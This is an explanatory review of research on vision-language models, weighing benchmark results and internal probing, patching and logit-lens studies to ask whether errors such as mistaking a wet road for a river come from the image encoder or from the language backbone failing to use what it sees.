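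Reliance on the prior generally fell with scale in Ma and colleagues' overall results, although they conclude that it does not improve with scale. In the InternVL3.5 family, the share of questions on which the model kept its no-image answer fell from 51.5% at 2 billion parameters to 30.0% at 38 billion. It also fell in the other families, except between the two largest InternVL3 models, where it was flat. Their conclusion holds better for particular categories of question, and in some of these, larger models relied more on their priors.

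Asking models to reason step by step did not help on either benchmark. On ViSiP-Bench, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 51.3% to 43.1%. On VIA-Bench, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 54.9% and 54.3% with two versions of the instruction, and 55.0% without it.

### Keeping the image and changing the question

If accuracy falls while the picture stays the same, the encoder cannot be the cause. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) applies this idea in a benchmark called VLM-Fix, which uses generated images of finished boards from four games: Tic-Tac-Toe, Connect Four, Reversi, and Dots and Boxes. For each board, the model must say who won or lost, once under the standard rule and once under a reversed rule, such as "three in a row loses". The prompt states the rule each time. There are no draws and each player wins half the boards, so guessing scores 50%.

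Across 14 models, accuracy was 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. All except Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse under the reversed rules. Alam then varied the wording and presentation.

| Version of the task | Standard rule | Reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1% | 52.5% |
| Meaningless tags instead ("KAP" and "POM") | 65.4% | 63.1% |
| Same tags, defined as favourable and unfavourable | 66.2% | 53.5% |
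| Direct question about the board, such as who has more pieces | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| Board typed out as text, no image | 69.2% | 58.6% |
| "Winner" and "loser", with step-by-step reasoning | 85.0% | 74.1% |

When Alam replaced "winner" with a nonsense word, most of the gap disappeared. When he told the models that the nonsense word meant a favourable outcome, the gap came back, although the picture and the rule were the same. The models evidently associated winning with the usual rule and had difficulty departing from it, which Alam calls "semantic fixation".

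A model that ignored the reversal entirely would give the same answers under both rules, so its accuracy under the reversed rule would be 100% minus its standard accuracy. Molmo2-4B, a small open model, scored 71.7% on Dots and Boxes under the standard rule, so ignoring the reversal would have given it 28.3%. It scored 22.7%, which is so far below 50% that it cannot come from guessing. The model must have been able to tell which player had more boxes, since it named the wrong player so consistently. This is about as clear a use failure as a test of answers can show. Across all the models, the same calculation predicts 32.9%, well below the actual 52.5%, so the average model did apply the reversed rule some of the time.

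Under the standard rules, the models were wrong on 33% of the boards shown as images and 31% of those typed out as text. Most of the errors on images therefore probably arise after the visual stage, although a typed grid causes reading problems of its own.

Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by about 20 points here, unlike on the illusions, possibly because a finished board contains plenty of clear evidence and writing out the steps helps the model count or compare it. With a six-fingered hand, the hard part is noticing the extra finger.

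By contrast, *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) relies as little as possible on reasoning and prior knowledge. Its 2,612 questions ask a model to count shapes, read letters against a noisy background, locate items in a grid or match a slightly distorted figure. The answers are numbers, short text or one of four options, depending on the task. Seven people averaged 96.49%, and the best model averaged about 50%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the scores are out of date.

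Expectations offer little help in counting overlapping triangles, so failures on these pictures point more towards perception. In a separate experiment, Kanade and Ganu shrank the figures to about the size of a single encoder patch, 14 by 14 pixels, and accuracy fell sharply, as one would expect if the encoder loses small details. But a small figure also occupies fewer of the patch vectors that the backbone has to search, so the result does not rule out that the backbone failed to use details the encoder had kept.

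Kanade and Ganu also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 67,000 new examples of the same tasks, which raised its average accuracy from 40.9% to 51.8%. They take the small gain as a sign of a fundamental limit in perception. But the calculation by Turgeman and Tirer showed that a model may need far more examples to learn to use a faint signal in high-dimensional features, so the small gain from one round of training could reflect either a limit in perception or too few examples.

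Benchmarks that score only final answers can miss perception failures too. Kanade and Ganu read Claude Sonnet 3.5's reasoning on 150 diagrams from intelligence tests, of which it solved 41%. In 29% of its correct solutions (about 18 of 62), the model had misread part of the picture.

### What the options give away

Ma and colleagues found that models could correctly answer more than 15% of the items in earlier benchmarks on language priors without the image. Some of these answers were lucky guesses. In other cases, the question contained a hint, as in "what is unusual in this image?", or the answer meant to be surprising was already likely under the model's language prior.

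Multiple-choice options raise scores even when the question doesn't hint at the answer. In *SPATIALAB*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) asked the same 1,400 questions about positions, distances and routes in real photographs with and without answer options. With four options, people scored 87.6% and the best model, InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.9%. When they had to write their own answers, people scored 64.9% and the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%.

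GPT-5-mini took both versions, and its score with options was 54.3%. Suppose it knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest at random among four options. Its score would be

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}$$

Setting this equal to 54.3% gives $k = 39\%$, very close to the model's score without options, so guessing could explain the whole difference. The same calculation for people gives 83%, but they scored only 64.9% without options. People could probably see just as much in both versions, so the written version must be harder for some other reason, perhaps because options show what kind of answer is expected. The same reason may account for part of the model's drop.

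Suppose a model answers "road" only 2% of the time when asked to describe the photograph of the wet road. If the question is "Is this a road or a river?", the model only needs to prefer a word it has already been given. It may well pass the test and still write "river" in its captions. A model that cannot distinguish the two would get about half of such questions right, so a two-option test can hide a use failure and can also make a perception failure look less severe.

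### Roads, weather and views from above

Documented cases of a VLM mistaking a road for a river are hard to find, whether in ground-level, aerial or satellite images. The driving studies' closest example is a milder error in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026), which asked models to explain their answers. The wrong explanations often included hazards that were not in the photograph, such as wet roads. The road that looks like a river is therefore best treated as an illustration, but researchers have tested models on several features of such a scene, including bad weather and faint lane markings.

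Gangisetty and colleagues wrote 26,788 yes-or-no questions about 520 images, most of them photographs taken from cars. A typical question is whether the driver should turn on the headlights. A program derives the correct answers from existing labels for weather, time of day, traffic lights and nearby objects. The study gives no human score. It tests six small open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

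LLaVA-OV 8B did best on the questions about weather, with 78.3%. The overall scores don't show how strongly some models favored one answer. Moondream 2B favored "yes" and was right on 76.0% of the questions whose answer was "yes" but only 46.5% of those whose answer was "no". SmolVLM 2.2B favored "no" and was right on 43.8% of the "yes" questions and 85.8% of the "no" questions. All six models did better at night than on clear days, probably because questions about headlights or caution at night can usually be answered "yes".

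Another set of questions was about where vehicles and pedestrians were and what they would do next. The scores for "yes" and "no" questions imply that the correct answer was "no" about three times in four. A program that always answered "no" would then score about 75%, and only Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored higher, at 78.8%.

Gangisetty and colleagues also replaced the photographs with a blank image. Models often still gave confident driving advice instead of pointing out that the image was blank. The main text describes performance without images as "strong" but gives no figures, so it is unclear how much of the 78.3% depended on the photographs.

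One test checked whether the models responded to what the pictures showed by comparing their answers on 24 clear scenes with their answers on versions with fog, rain and snow. On average the models changed their answers in 29% of cases, ranging from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma 3B. This measure counts all changes, whether or not they are correct. Fog should change an answer about headlights, for example, but not one about whether a traffic light is red. A low figure therefore suggests that a model is largely insensitive to the weather, but a high figure doesn't show that its changes are appropriate.

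Results on negated questions were much like Alam's. When the wording was negated, for example from "should" to "should not", accuracy on the weather questions was between 37% and 52% for five of the models and 73% for Qwen2.5-VL. Ordinary rephrasing had far less effect. Because the photograph was the same, most of this failure must come from how the models process language.

At junctions, the models scored between 78% and 87% on questions about what was visible, but between 34% and 81% on questions about hazards. Gangisetty and colleagues conclude that the models' main limitation is in turning visual information into a decision. They may be right, but the two sets of questions also differ in other ways. A hazard can depend on a small detail, such as a half-hidden pedestrian, that the simpler questions don't test. The hazard answers scored as correct also come from rules that combine several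 labels, and a sensible driver might disagree with some of those answers.

In *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, Cheng and Li (2026) damaged street photographs with motion blur, darkness or a black rectangle over part of the scene. They asked models to describe each scene, name the objects in it and judge whether it was safe to drive on. By their measure, Qwen2-VL got the safety question wrong on all the undamaged photographs and on 98% to 100% of the damaged ones, depending on the type of damage. These rates are high because only 4% of its answers on the undamaged photographs contained a "yes" or "no" that the software could read, and the scoring counts every uncertain or unclear answer as wrong.

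In one example, a black rectangle covers the centre of the view, and a model from OpenAI's GPT family replies that it is uncertain because it cannot see much of the scene. That is arguably the best answer, since the image leaves the question open, but it would get no credit on a test that accepts only "safe" or "unsafe".

The measure is also unreliable for CLIP, the contrastive encoder. CLIP's error rate on the safety question fell from 58% on the undamaged photographs to 24% with moderate blur. Blur cannot have improved its vision, so CLIP had probably shifted towards the answer that was more often correct.

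Cheng and Li's figures for missing objects are easier to interpret. Qwen2-VL failed to mention at least one kind of safety-critical object, such as pedestrians or traffic signs, in 72% of the undamaged photographs and 86% of the heavily blurred ones. If the blur completely removed a pedestrian from the image, the extra omission is neither a perception failure nor a use failure. The 72% on undamaged photographs is more worrying, although a model can see a traffic sign and leave it out of a short description.

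The closest test to the white line in the wet road is *RoadBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which concentrates on painted road markings. It has 3,040 questions about satellite images and photographs taken from cars in five Chinese cities. A model must count the lanes, work out which way each lane leads, correct a faulty map or decide whether the car is on a main road or a service road. Most answers are numbers, directions or coordinates that the model has to write itself. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people score. They kept only items that their human checkers could identify correctly, and they assume that a person with the relevant knowledge would answer every question correctly.

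They compared 20 models from 2024 and 2025 with simple rules that ignore the image. For lane directions, the rule is a table of common arrangements for a given number of lanes, and it was right on 58.7% of the satellite images. Only GPT-5-Mini did better, with 66.2%, while GPT-5 scored 57.9%. In photographs taken from a car, where the markings look larger, GPT-5 scored 62.6% and the rule scored 60.5%. On the choice between main road and service road, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Pro led with 74.8% and most of the others scored below 60%.

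Combining the satellite image with the street photograph helped little. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro both did worse at counting lanes with the two images together than with the street photograph alone. *PAVE* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that VLMs lose track of a lane when they have to match it across such views.

Among Zhang and colleagues' photographs taken from cars, 46 had hidden road markings, but a person could still work out the lanes from other evidence such as overhead signs. GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro did substantially better on these photographs than on the rest. This bears on the white line because both models apparently use large signs more easily than thin lines of paint. The result is consistent with either an encoder that loses thin lines or a backbone that has learned to read signs but has had little practice with lane markings.

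Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned three small Qwen3-VL models on a separate training set. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, rose from 53.9% to 83.0% on main and service roads, well above Gemini-2.5-Pro. On lane directions in photographs taken from a car, it rose from 6.4% to 67.8%. Such large gains suggest that the images contain much evidence that the original models did not use, although part of the gain may come from learning which answers are common. On lane directions in satellite images, all three fine-tuned models scored 33.8%, far below the rule that doesn't use the image.

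Aerial and satellite images cause further errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, give examples of models inventing a swing where none was visible, missing vehicles entering a car park and giving a basketball court the wrong colour. They report average scores across four sets of questions about such images of 53.5% for GPT-4o, 61.1% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 68.9% for the open model Qwen3.5-9B.

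Liu and colleagues check the reasoning as well as the answer. They had three other models compare each piece of reasoning with the image and the correct answer, then trained a small hallucination detector on the majority verdicts. They used it to screen about 20,000 answers from a model they had fine-tuned on remote-sensing questions. Only 6,750 were both correct and free of detected hallucinations. This figure is rough, because the detector is itself a VLM and may misread the same images. Still, some of the rejected answers were correct but came with faulty descriptions, which is consistent with Kanade and Ganu's intelligence tests.

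### Scores of the latest models

Models have improved quickly on visual tests during 2026, but they have closed the gap with people unevenly. At the start of the year, Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7% on *BabyVision*, a set of 388 visual puzzles that need very little language. That was below the level of six-year-old children, and adults averaged 94.1%. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists GPT-5.2 at 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 14.2%. No model scored above 20.5% at counting stacked blocks, while people scored 100%.

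By September, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra matched people on spatial reasoning in flat images, scoring 96.0%, and did better than specialised vision systems at finding and outlining objects. All six leading models in the comparison did well on recognition, counting, reading text and telling similar things apart, but visual logic puzzles remained harder. Several were also competitive on driving scenes, so the failures of the small models in Gangisetty and colleagues' study do not show how the best models perform.

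*HumanSightBench* (November 2026) includes only questions that people can solve, that have one correct answer and that a model cannot answer from the text alone. The highest overall score was 65.6%, even though a question counted as solved if any of three attempts was correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on distinguishing fine details but 31.7% on grounding, which means locating the part of an image that a description refers to.

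*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* reports that the same model scored 93.1% on visual grounding, close to human performance. The two tests use the same word for tasks of very different difficulty, and neither score measures the model's general ability. Finding out whether GPT-6 Astra would notice a faint white line on a wet road would require testing it on similar scenes.

Results from October fall between these extremes. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports scores on PerceptionBench, which tests ten visual abilities separately. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.7% on locating things, 62.1% on attributes such as colour and 55.5% on depth. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 70.4%, 60.9% and 51.5% on the same three abilities. Depth and surface help distinguish a wet road from water, so these scores give little reassurance about ambiguous scenes.

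*MarrBench* (2026), also from November, gives AI agents classic computer-vision tasks, such as tracing outlines and finding defects. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 65.2 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both averaged 60.2. The uncertainty is about nine points either way, so the test does not clearly separate the three models.

In one task, a photograph of a circuit board shows two defects: a thin stray trace and a blob of solder joining two contacts. Gemini 4 Argon and Qwen3.8-Max marked both. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked the solder but missed the trace. The trace must be visible in the original image, since two models found it, but it might have been lost when the other models resized or encoded the image. It might also have reached their language backbones without affecting the output. Someone would have to examine the models' internal activations to find out which happened.

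## Measurements inside the model

Researchers can record an open model's activations, the numbers each layer computes while the model processes an image and a question. They can look for a detail, such as the stray trace or the white line on the wet road, at each stage between the encoder and the answer. Most recent studies that do this conclude that models capture the visual information but fail to use it. This conclusion is well supported for some questions, such as which of two objects is nearer, but several of the headline figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

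### How probes, readouts and patching work

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one for roads and rivers, a researcher runs labelled photographs through the model and saves the vector $h$ that one layer produces for each. The researcher then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

is close to 1 for roads and close to 0 for rivers. The model itself stays as it was. If the probe also classifies new photographs correctly, the vectors at that layer distinguish roads from rivers, and a weighted sum of their entries is enough to do it.

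Testing the probe on new photographs is essential because, with 1,000 numbers per image, it can fit any labels for a few hundred training images, even random ones. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* describes a further check, in which each probe is retrained 1,000 times on shuffled answers and the real probe's score is compared with the 95th percentile of the resulting scores.

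Repeating the probe at every layer shows where a distinction appears or fades. The logit lens also examines each layer but needs no training. It takes an intermediate layer's vector at the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers, and feeds it directly into the model's final output step. This gives every word a score, called a logit, so researchers can compare "road" with "river" after each layer. A low score for "road" in an early layer is weak evidence that the information is missing, since early layers may store it in a form that the output step cannot use.

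A layer can also contain information that doesn't affect the answer. Activation patching tests for an effect. The researcher runs the model on two images, copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second, and runs the remaining layers. If the answer changes, something in the copied activations influences it.

### Pairs that CLIP nearly merges

The best-known case for perception failure is *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong et al., January 2024). Tong and colleagues searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics for "CLIP-blind pairs", images that CLIP encodes almost the same way but that DINOv2, an encoder trained without captions, encodes differently. They inspected 150 pairs by eye and wrote a question about the difference in each, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

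People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly. Of the models tested, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat the 25% expected from guessing on whole pairs of questions, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people. Newer models do better but have not caught up. On single questions, where guessing gives about 50%, *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) reports 53% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 63% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 75% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

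Tong and colleagues also sorted the differences into nine patterns, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested ten CLIP-type encoders on them, the largest with 5 billion parameters. The best encoder matched 39.3% of the pairs to their descriptions, and scaling up helped with only two patterns. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP encoders, tended to do badly on the same patterns as CLIP, with a correlation above 0.7.

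That correlation rests on nine points, with only 15 pairs behind each of CLIP's scores, and some patterns may be hard for every part of a model. The search also used only one summary vector per image. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, so even the summary may contain the difference, and LLaVA's backbone receives the patch vectors as well. This is consistent with Li and colleagues, who found a large gap between CLIP and LLaVA with the same encoder weights. They also converted models like LLaVA into CLIP-style encoders by contrastive fine-tuning, and these still beat CLIP when tested by cosine similarity. CLIP's training evidently leaves some visible differences only weakly represented, but the pairs don't show how many of them the rest of a model could recover.

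### Reading the encoder directly

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares answers read directly from an encoder's features with the answers of a VLM built on the same encoder. It uses four encoders, each frozen and connected to the same language model, and six tasks that need little knowledge of the world. In the point-matching tasks, one image has a marked point and a second image has four lettered points, one of which corresponds to it. The direct readout picks the lettered point whose patch vector is most similar to the marked point's. The table gives the results for CLIP.

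| Task | CLIP features read directly | VLM using CLIP | Same VLM, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is nearer | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Same point under new light or viewpoint | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Same part on a similar object | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Part with the same use, such as a handle | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
| Same art style | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Odd object out | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

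On most of these tasks the VLM did about as well without the picture as with it. A common objection to probes is that the probe, rather than the encoder, does the work. That objection has little force here, because five of the six readouts involve no training at all. (For distance, Fu and colleagues trained a small network on indoor photographs.)

The comparison does favour the direct readout in another way, because the researchers supply the positions of the lettered points. The VLM has to find the letters in the picture, work out which point each belongs to and then compare the patches. A model that is able to compare the patches could still fail to find the letters.

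Fu and colleagues then looked for the stage where the errors arise. The readout still worked on the connector's output and in nearly all the backbone's layers, and its performance dropped sharply only in the last layer on some tasks. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt helped very little. They then fine-tuned the encoder, the connector and the backbone separately on 5,000 examples per task, changing 16.7 million parameters each time. Tuning the backbone gave the largest gain on most tasks.

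Tuning the backbone also changed which answer letters the model favoured. Fu and colleagues measured this with total variation distance, which is 0 when the model gives each letter as often as the answer key does and 1 when the two never overlap. On matching parts of similar objects, the distance was 0.34 before tuning, 0.08 after tuning the backbone, and 0.39 after tuning either of the model's other two components. Attention to the marked points and their letters also rose, so the backbone may mainly have learned to find the letters. That would still fix a failure to use what the encoder provides, but it would be a narrower change than learning to see depth, for example. Fu and colleagues do not claim that encoders are good enough for every task. They report one exception among ready-made VLMs, in which InternVL's features could not support a task and the full model did no better.

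The result is similar for surface slant, which is how far a surface tilts. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) describes probes on a VLM that is poor at judging slant from texture alone. The bottleneck was where the visual features meet the language model, not in the encoder. A probe on the raw patches, before the encoder had processed them, explained only 3% of the variation in slant. This is a useful control because a probe that could calculate slant by itself would have succeeded there too.

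The closest match to the wet road is in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026). Nearer objects usually look larger and sit lower in a picture. Zou and Marttinen used rendered scenes and real photographs in which these cues are misleading, like the long, shining, winding shape of the wet road. Models of several families and sizes shifted towards the misleading cue, but the correct depth order could be decoded from the vectors of the two objects, even on questions the model got wrong.

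They then strengthened that signal in the object vectors, using the model's own depth reading rather than the true depths, and some wrong answers became right without any change to the parameters. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the answers could improve only if the backbone could use the strengthened signal. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also improves answers without training. It masks the image to highlight the regions that a model's deeper layers attend to, which raises accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models.

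### Blue bananas

The language prior should cause the most errors when a picture contradicts it. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on 493 images of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, and 727 images in which the usual order of sizes is reversed. They use "arbitration" to mean the competition between the answer in the picture and the answer the language prior suggests.

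The logit lens was applied to each layer to find the first point at which "blue" stably overtakes "yellow". On the colour images, this happened between 36% and 71% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. By the final layer, "blue" scored higher than "yellow" on 96% of the images in LLaVA-OneVision, 87% in the 26-billion-parameter InternVL2 and only 58% in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL2.

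Linear probes on the backbone's activations could identify the colour early, with an AUC above 0.86 in every model after a tenth of the layers and above 0.99 by the middle layers. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The probes were about equally confident whether the model went on to favour "blue" or "yellow". Since the picture is the only source of the colour, the encoder and connector must have passed it on, so errors on these images look like failures to use it.

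The sorting of images into successes and failures is less reliable than it appears. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues call an image a success if "blue" outscores "yellow" in the final layer. By this definition InternVL2 succeeds on 58% of images, but in a later experiment on 293 of the same 493 images, its accuracy before any intervention was 83.6%. For Qwen2-VL the two figures are 75% and 88.4%. Many of the supposed failures must have been images the models answered correctly, so it is not surprising that the two groups looked alike inside the models. They also find that the final-layer gap between the two scores predicts which models succeed, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across seven models, but this result is nearly automatic because success is defined by the sign of that gap.

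In the patching experiment, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues copied activations from a run on the normal yellow banana into a run on the blue one, using 100 colour images for each of nine models. When they copied every position in a layer, 60% to 84% of outputs changed from the colour shown to the usual colour. Copying only the last position, the standard method in text-only language models, changed 0–1% of outputs. Copying only the text positions changed 0–2%, while copying only the image positions produced most or all of the effect of copying every position.

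The patch replaces a blue banana's activations with a yellow one's partway through the model, so "yellow" is then the correct description of what the later layers receive. The 60–84% result establishes that these models take the colour from the image vectors and usually use it. It does not measure the share of errors that arbitration causes. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues stress that none of the 900 patched runs flipped from "yellow" to "blue", but activations from a yellow banana were very unlikely to cause that. To test the failures, researchers would start from runs that wrongly ended in "yellow" and try to correct them.

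Their last experiment comes nearer to this. They steered the model by adding the average difference in activations between altered and normal images at every position while it ran. A variant adjusted 100 selected components of the activations instead. The best gain in each of three models was between 2.0 and 3.8 points. InternVL2 gained the most, from 83.6% to 87.4%. Steering corrected 14 of its roughly 48 errors and introduced 3 new ones, a net reduction of just under a quarter. An average over many colours can probably indicate that an object's colour is unusual but not which colour it is, which may be why most errors remained. Steering worked best in early layers and did almost nothing at the layer where "blue" overtakes "yellow".

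A blue banana is also easy to see because its colour fills many image patches, while the line on the wet road may fill three. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues list ambiguous natural scenes among the cases they have not tested.

### When blurring the evidence changes nothing

Zhang measures use of the image by removing part of it. Software finds the region that a question is about and blurs it heavily, and Zhang compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after:

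$$\mathrm{VSI}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(\cdot\mid \text{image},\text{question})\;\|\;f(\cdot\mid \text{blurred image},\text{question})\big)$$

Zhang calls a sample insensitive when its Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is below 0.05. Across six models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of samples were insensitive. The insensitive samples overlapped somewhat between models, with an average rank correlation of 0.40.

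To test whether the encoders had captured the blur, Zhang trained a probe on each model's encoder to tell blurred images from clean ones. On 83 insensitive samples, the probes were right 72–79% of the time, but the models' top answer token changed on only 2–11% of those samples. Zhang subtracted the rate of answer changes from the probe accuracy and reported an "encoder–LLM gap" above 0.65 for every model.

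That subtraction exaggerates the gap, because a probe that guesses at random is already right half the time. For Qwen3-VL the figures are 0.734 and 0.024, a gap of 0.71, but random guessing would have given a gap of 0.48. Sample selection also partly explains Qwen3-VL's 2%, since Zhang picked the 83 samples out of 200 because blurring them barely changed that model's output. The other five models changed their top token on 6–11% of samples. Their figures are less circular, but the selection would lower them too, because the models overlap in what they ignore.

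An unchanged answer may also be correct. If someone asks whether a photograph contains a person, a blurred person is often still recognisable, and if there is no person, blurring should not change the answer from "no" to "yes". On POPE, a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if objects are present, Qwen3-VL was wrong on only 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of its answers. On the CLIP-blind pairs, it made fewer errors on the least sensitive fifth (15%) than on the most sensitive (25%). Models also do not generally ignore pictures. Blurring the whole image cut the share of Qwen3-VL's answers that were insensitive from 42% to 6%.

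The probe's main limitation is that it only tests whether the encoder registers blur. Blur removes fine texture throughout a region, and an encoder could register that loss while giving almost the same features to wet tarmac and still water. Finding weights $w$ that separate blurred from clean images does not show that another set of weights can separate roads from rivers. Zhang's most telling cases are the 11 samples on which three models were all confidently wrong and their outputs barely changed under blur. Even these could be perception failures, since the encoder could have registered that a region was blurred but lost the detail in question.

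### Missing facts and missing pairs

Some errors come from missing knowledge rather than a failure to see or use the image. A model may recognise an insect but not know where it lives. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) sort such cases by asking the model a series of questions. The model counts as recognising the subject if it answers "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones. If it passes this test but still answers the original question wrongly, they ask that question again with the name supplied. A correct answer then means the model knew the fact but could not recall it from the picture.

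They tested four open VLMs on 2,116 questions about plants and animals and 4,863 about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks and so on |
|---|---|---|
| Does not reliably recognise the subject | 6–26% | 9–23% |
| Recognises it, answers only when given the name | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognises it, still wrong when given the name | 51–64% | 37–38% |

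The middle row is the closest to a use failure, and it makes up a sizeable minority everywhere. But the recognition test is coarse, because the wrong names are drawn at random from the same broad group, such as other mammals. A model may therefore pass with only a rough idea of the species. Vo and colleagues describe their labels as operational, not causal.

Vo and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations from before it starts to answer. The best probe scored 97 out of 100 (random guessing gives 31) at distinguishing images that had become unrecognisable from images of subjects the model never knew. The researchers had made the unrecognisable images by blurring, compressing or adding noise to photographs, so the probe may only be detecting that damage. A probe for whether the model knew a fact but could not recall it scored 53.5, barely above the 49.8 of guessing. When the researchers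 used the probes to choose a remedy for each question, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points, but much of that gain came from GPT-5, which named the subject or supplied the facts.

In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) identify a different gap, between what a VLM's components can do separately and what the VLM can name. They trained a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder that had learned to classify images but had never been trained on captions. They removed every example of certain concepts, such as pizza, umbrella and toothbrush, from the paired image-text training data. The encoder could classify all of these concepts, and the language model could already use the words for them. The finished VLM called a pizza a pie and an umbrella a kite. It named the missing concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared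 with 87.3% for a version trained on the full data. In smaller captioning models, the figures were 1.2% and 84.0%.

The encoder had already learned to classify these objects, so their absence from the answers is a use failure as defined here, but it differs from cases where the model has two candidate answers and selects the wrong one. The distinction between the objects reached the connector, but training had never linked it to a word. A probe would detect the information, yet the backbone still could not use it. Failures in which the information is "present in the features" can therefore need very different amounts of training to fix.

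Gideoni and colleagues explain the failure with some linear algebra. Let $v_i$ be the vector for concept $i$ in the vision model and $w_i$ the vector for the same concept in the language model. A linear map that sends every $v_i$ to its $w_i$ exists if and only if, for all numbers $a_i$,

$$\sum_i a_i v_i=0\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;\sum_i a_i w_i=0$$

A connector trained on horses and stripes can be expected to place zebras correctly only if the vision and text models share the same structure. If the vector for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes" in one, the same must hold in the other. Tests found that it often does not. On analogies such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK, all the text models tested placed the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and all the vision models less than 45%. Without a shared structure, the connector has to learn zebras from examples.

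They expect the mismatch to persist in larger models and with more complex connectors because, they argue, a connector cannot recover lost information. That argument is weaker for a VLM, which goes from picture to words. A caption that says "green" loses the exact shade, but a VLM only has to discard the shade, not recover it. Their own model named 87% of the concepts once it had paired examples. They also trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different encoders, and the versions whose encoders more closely matched the language model did better on four benchmarks of typical VLM failures. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge that they have not shown that repairing the mismatch removes the failures.

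Shahgir, Chen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that VLMs can reason only about visual things that correspond to known words. Roads and rivers both have common names, and paired image-text data must contain many examples of each. If training data caused the error on the wet road, the data more likely lacks coverage of the cues that distinguish the two, because few captions depend on whether a shining surface has ripples.

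### An experiment for the wet road

A probe could settle the question for roads and rivers if it had to distinguish photographs of wet roads that resemble rivers from photographs of rivers that resemble roads. Researchers would first have people label the photographs at the resolution the encoder receives, and would put any that people cannot identify at that size in a separate set.

Training the probe would take perhaps a thousand or more photographs of each kind, because a classifier is slow to learn to use a faint signal, as Turgeman and Tirer's calculation showed. The probe should also read each patch separately and combine the strongest responses, so that averaging does not weaken the signal from the white line. Training and test photographs should come from different places, so that the probe cannot succeed by recognising a particular valley.

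The model and the probe should then classify the same held-out images of roads and rivers. Suppose the model gets 60 of 100 roads and 90 of 100 rivers right. If the probe gets 85 roads and 90 rivers right, it has extracted information that is missing from the model's answers. If it gets 85 roads and 65 rivers right, its total is the same as the model's, 150, and it may differ only in answering "road" more often.

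The probe's success could still come from something other than the road, such as a car or the kind of trees that grow by water. To check, the researchers could digitally erase the lane line and the guardrail and see whether the probe's score for "road" falls. Erasing plain tarmac in the same way would show how much of the fall comes from the editing.

The final step is an intervention like Zou and Marttinen's. The researchers would strengthen the road-or-river signal in the backbone's image vectors, toward whichever label the probe predicts, and check whether the model now answers "road" for the roads it had misread and still answers "river" for rivers. They would use a random change of the same size as the control. Different combinations of results would point to different causes.

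| Probe on encoder output | Probe on connector output | Strengthening the signal | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beats the model | Beats the model | Corrects answers | The backbone can read the evidence but gives it too little weight |
| Beats the model | Beats the model | Changes nothing | The backbone has not learned to read the evidence in this form |
| Beats the model | No better than the model | Not applicable | The connector loses the evidence or makes it hard to read |
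| No better than the model | No better than the model | Not applicable | Perception failure, if stronger probes also fail |

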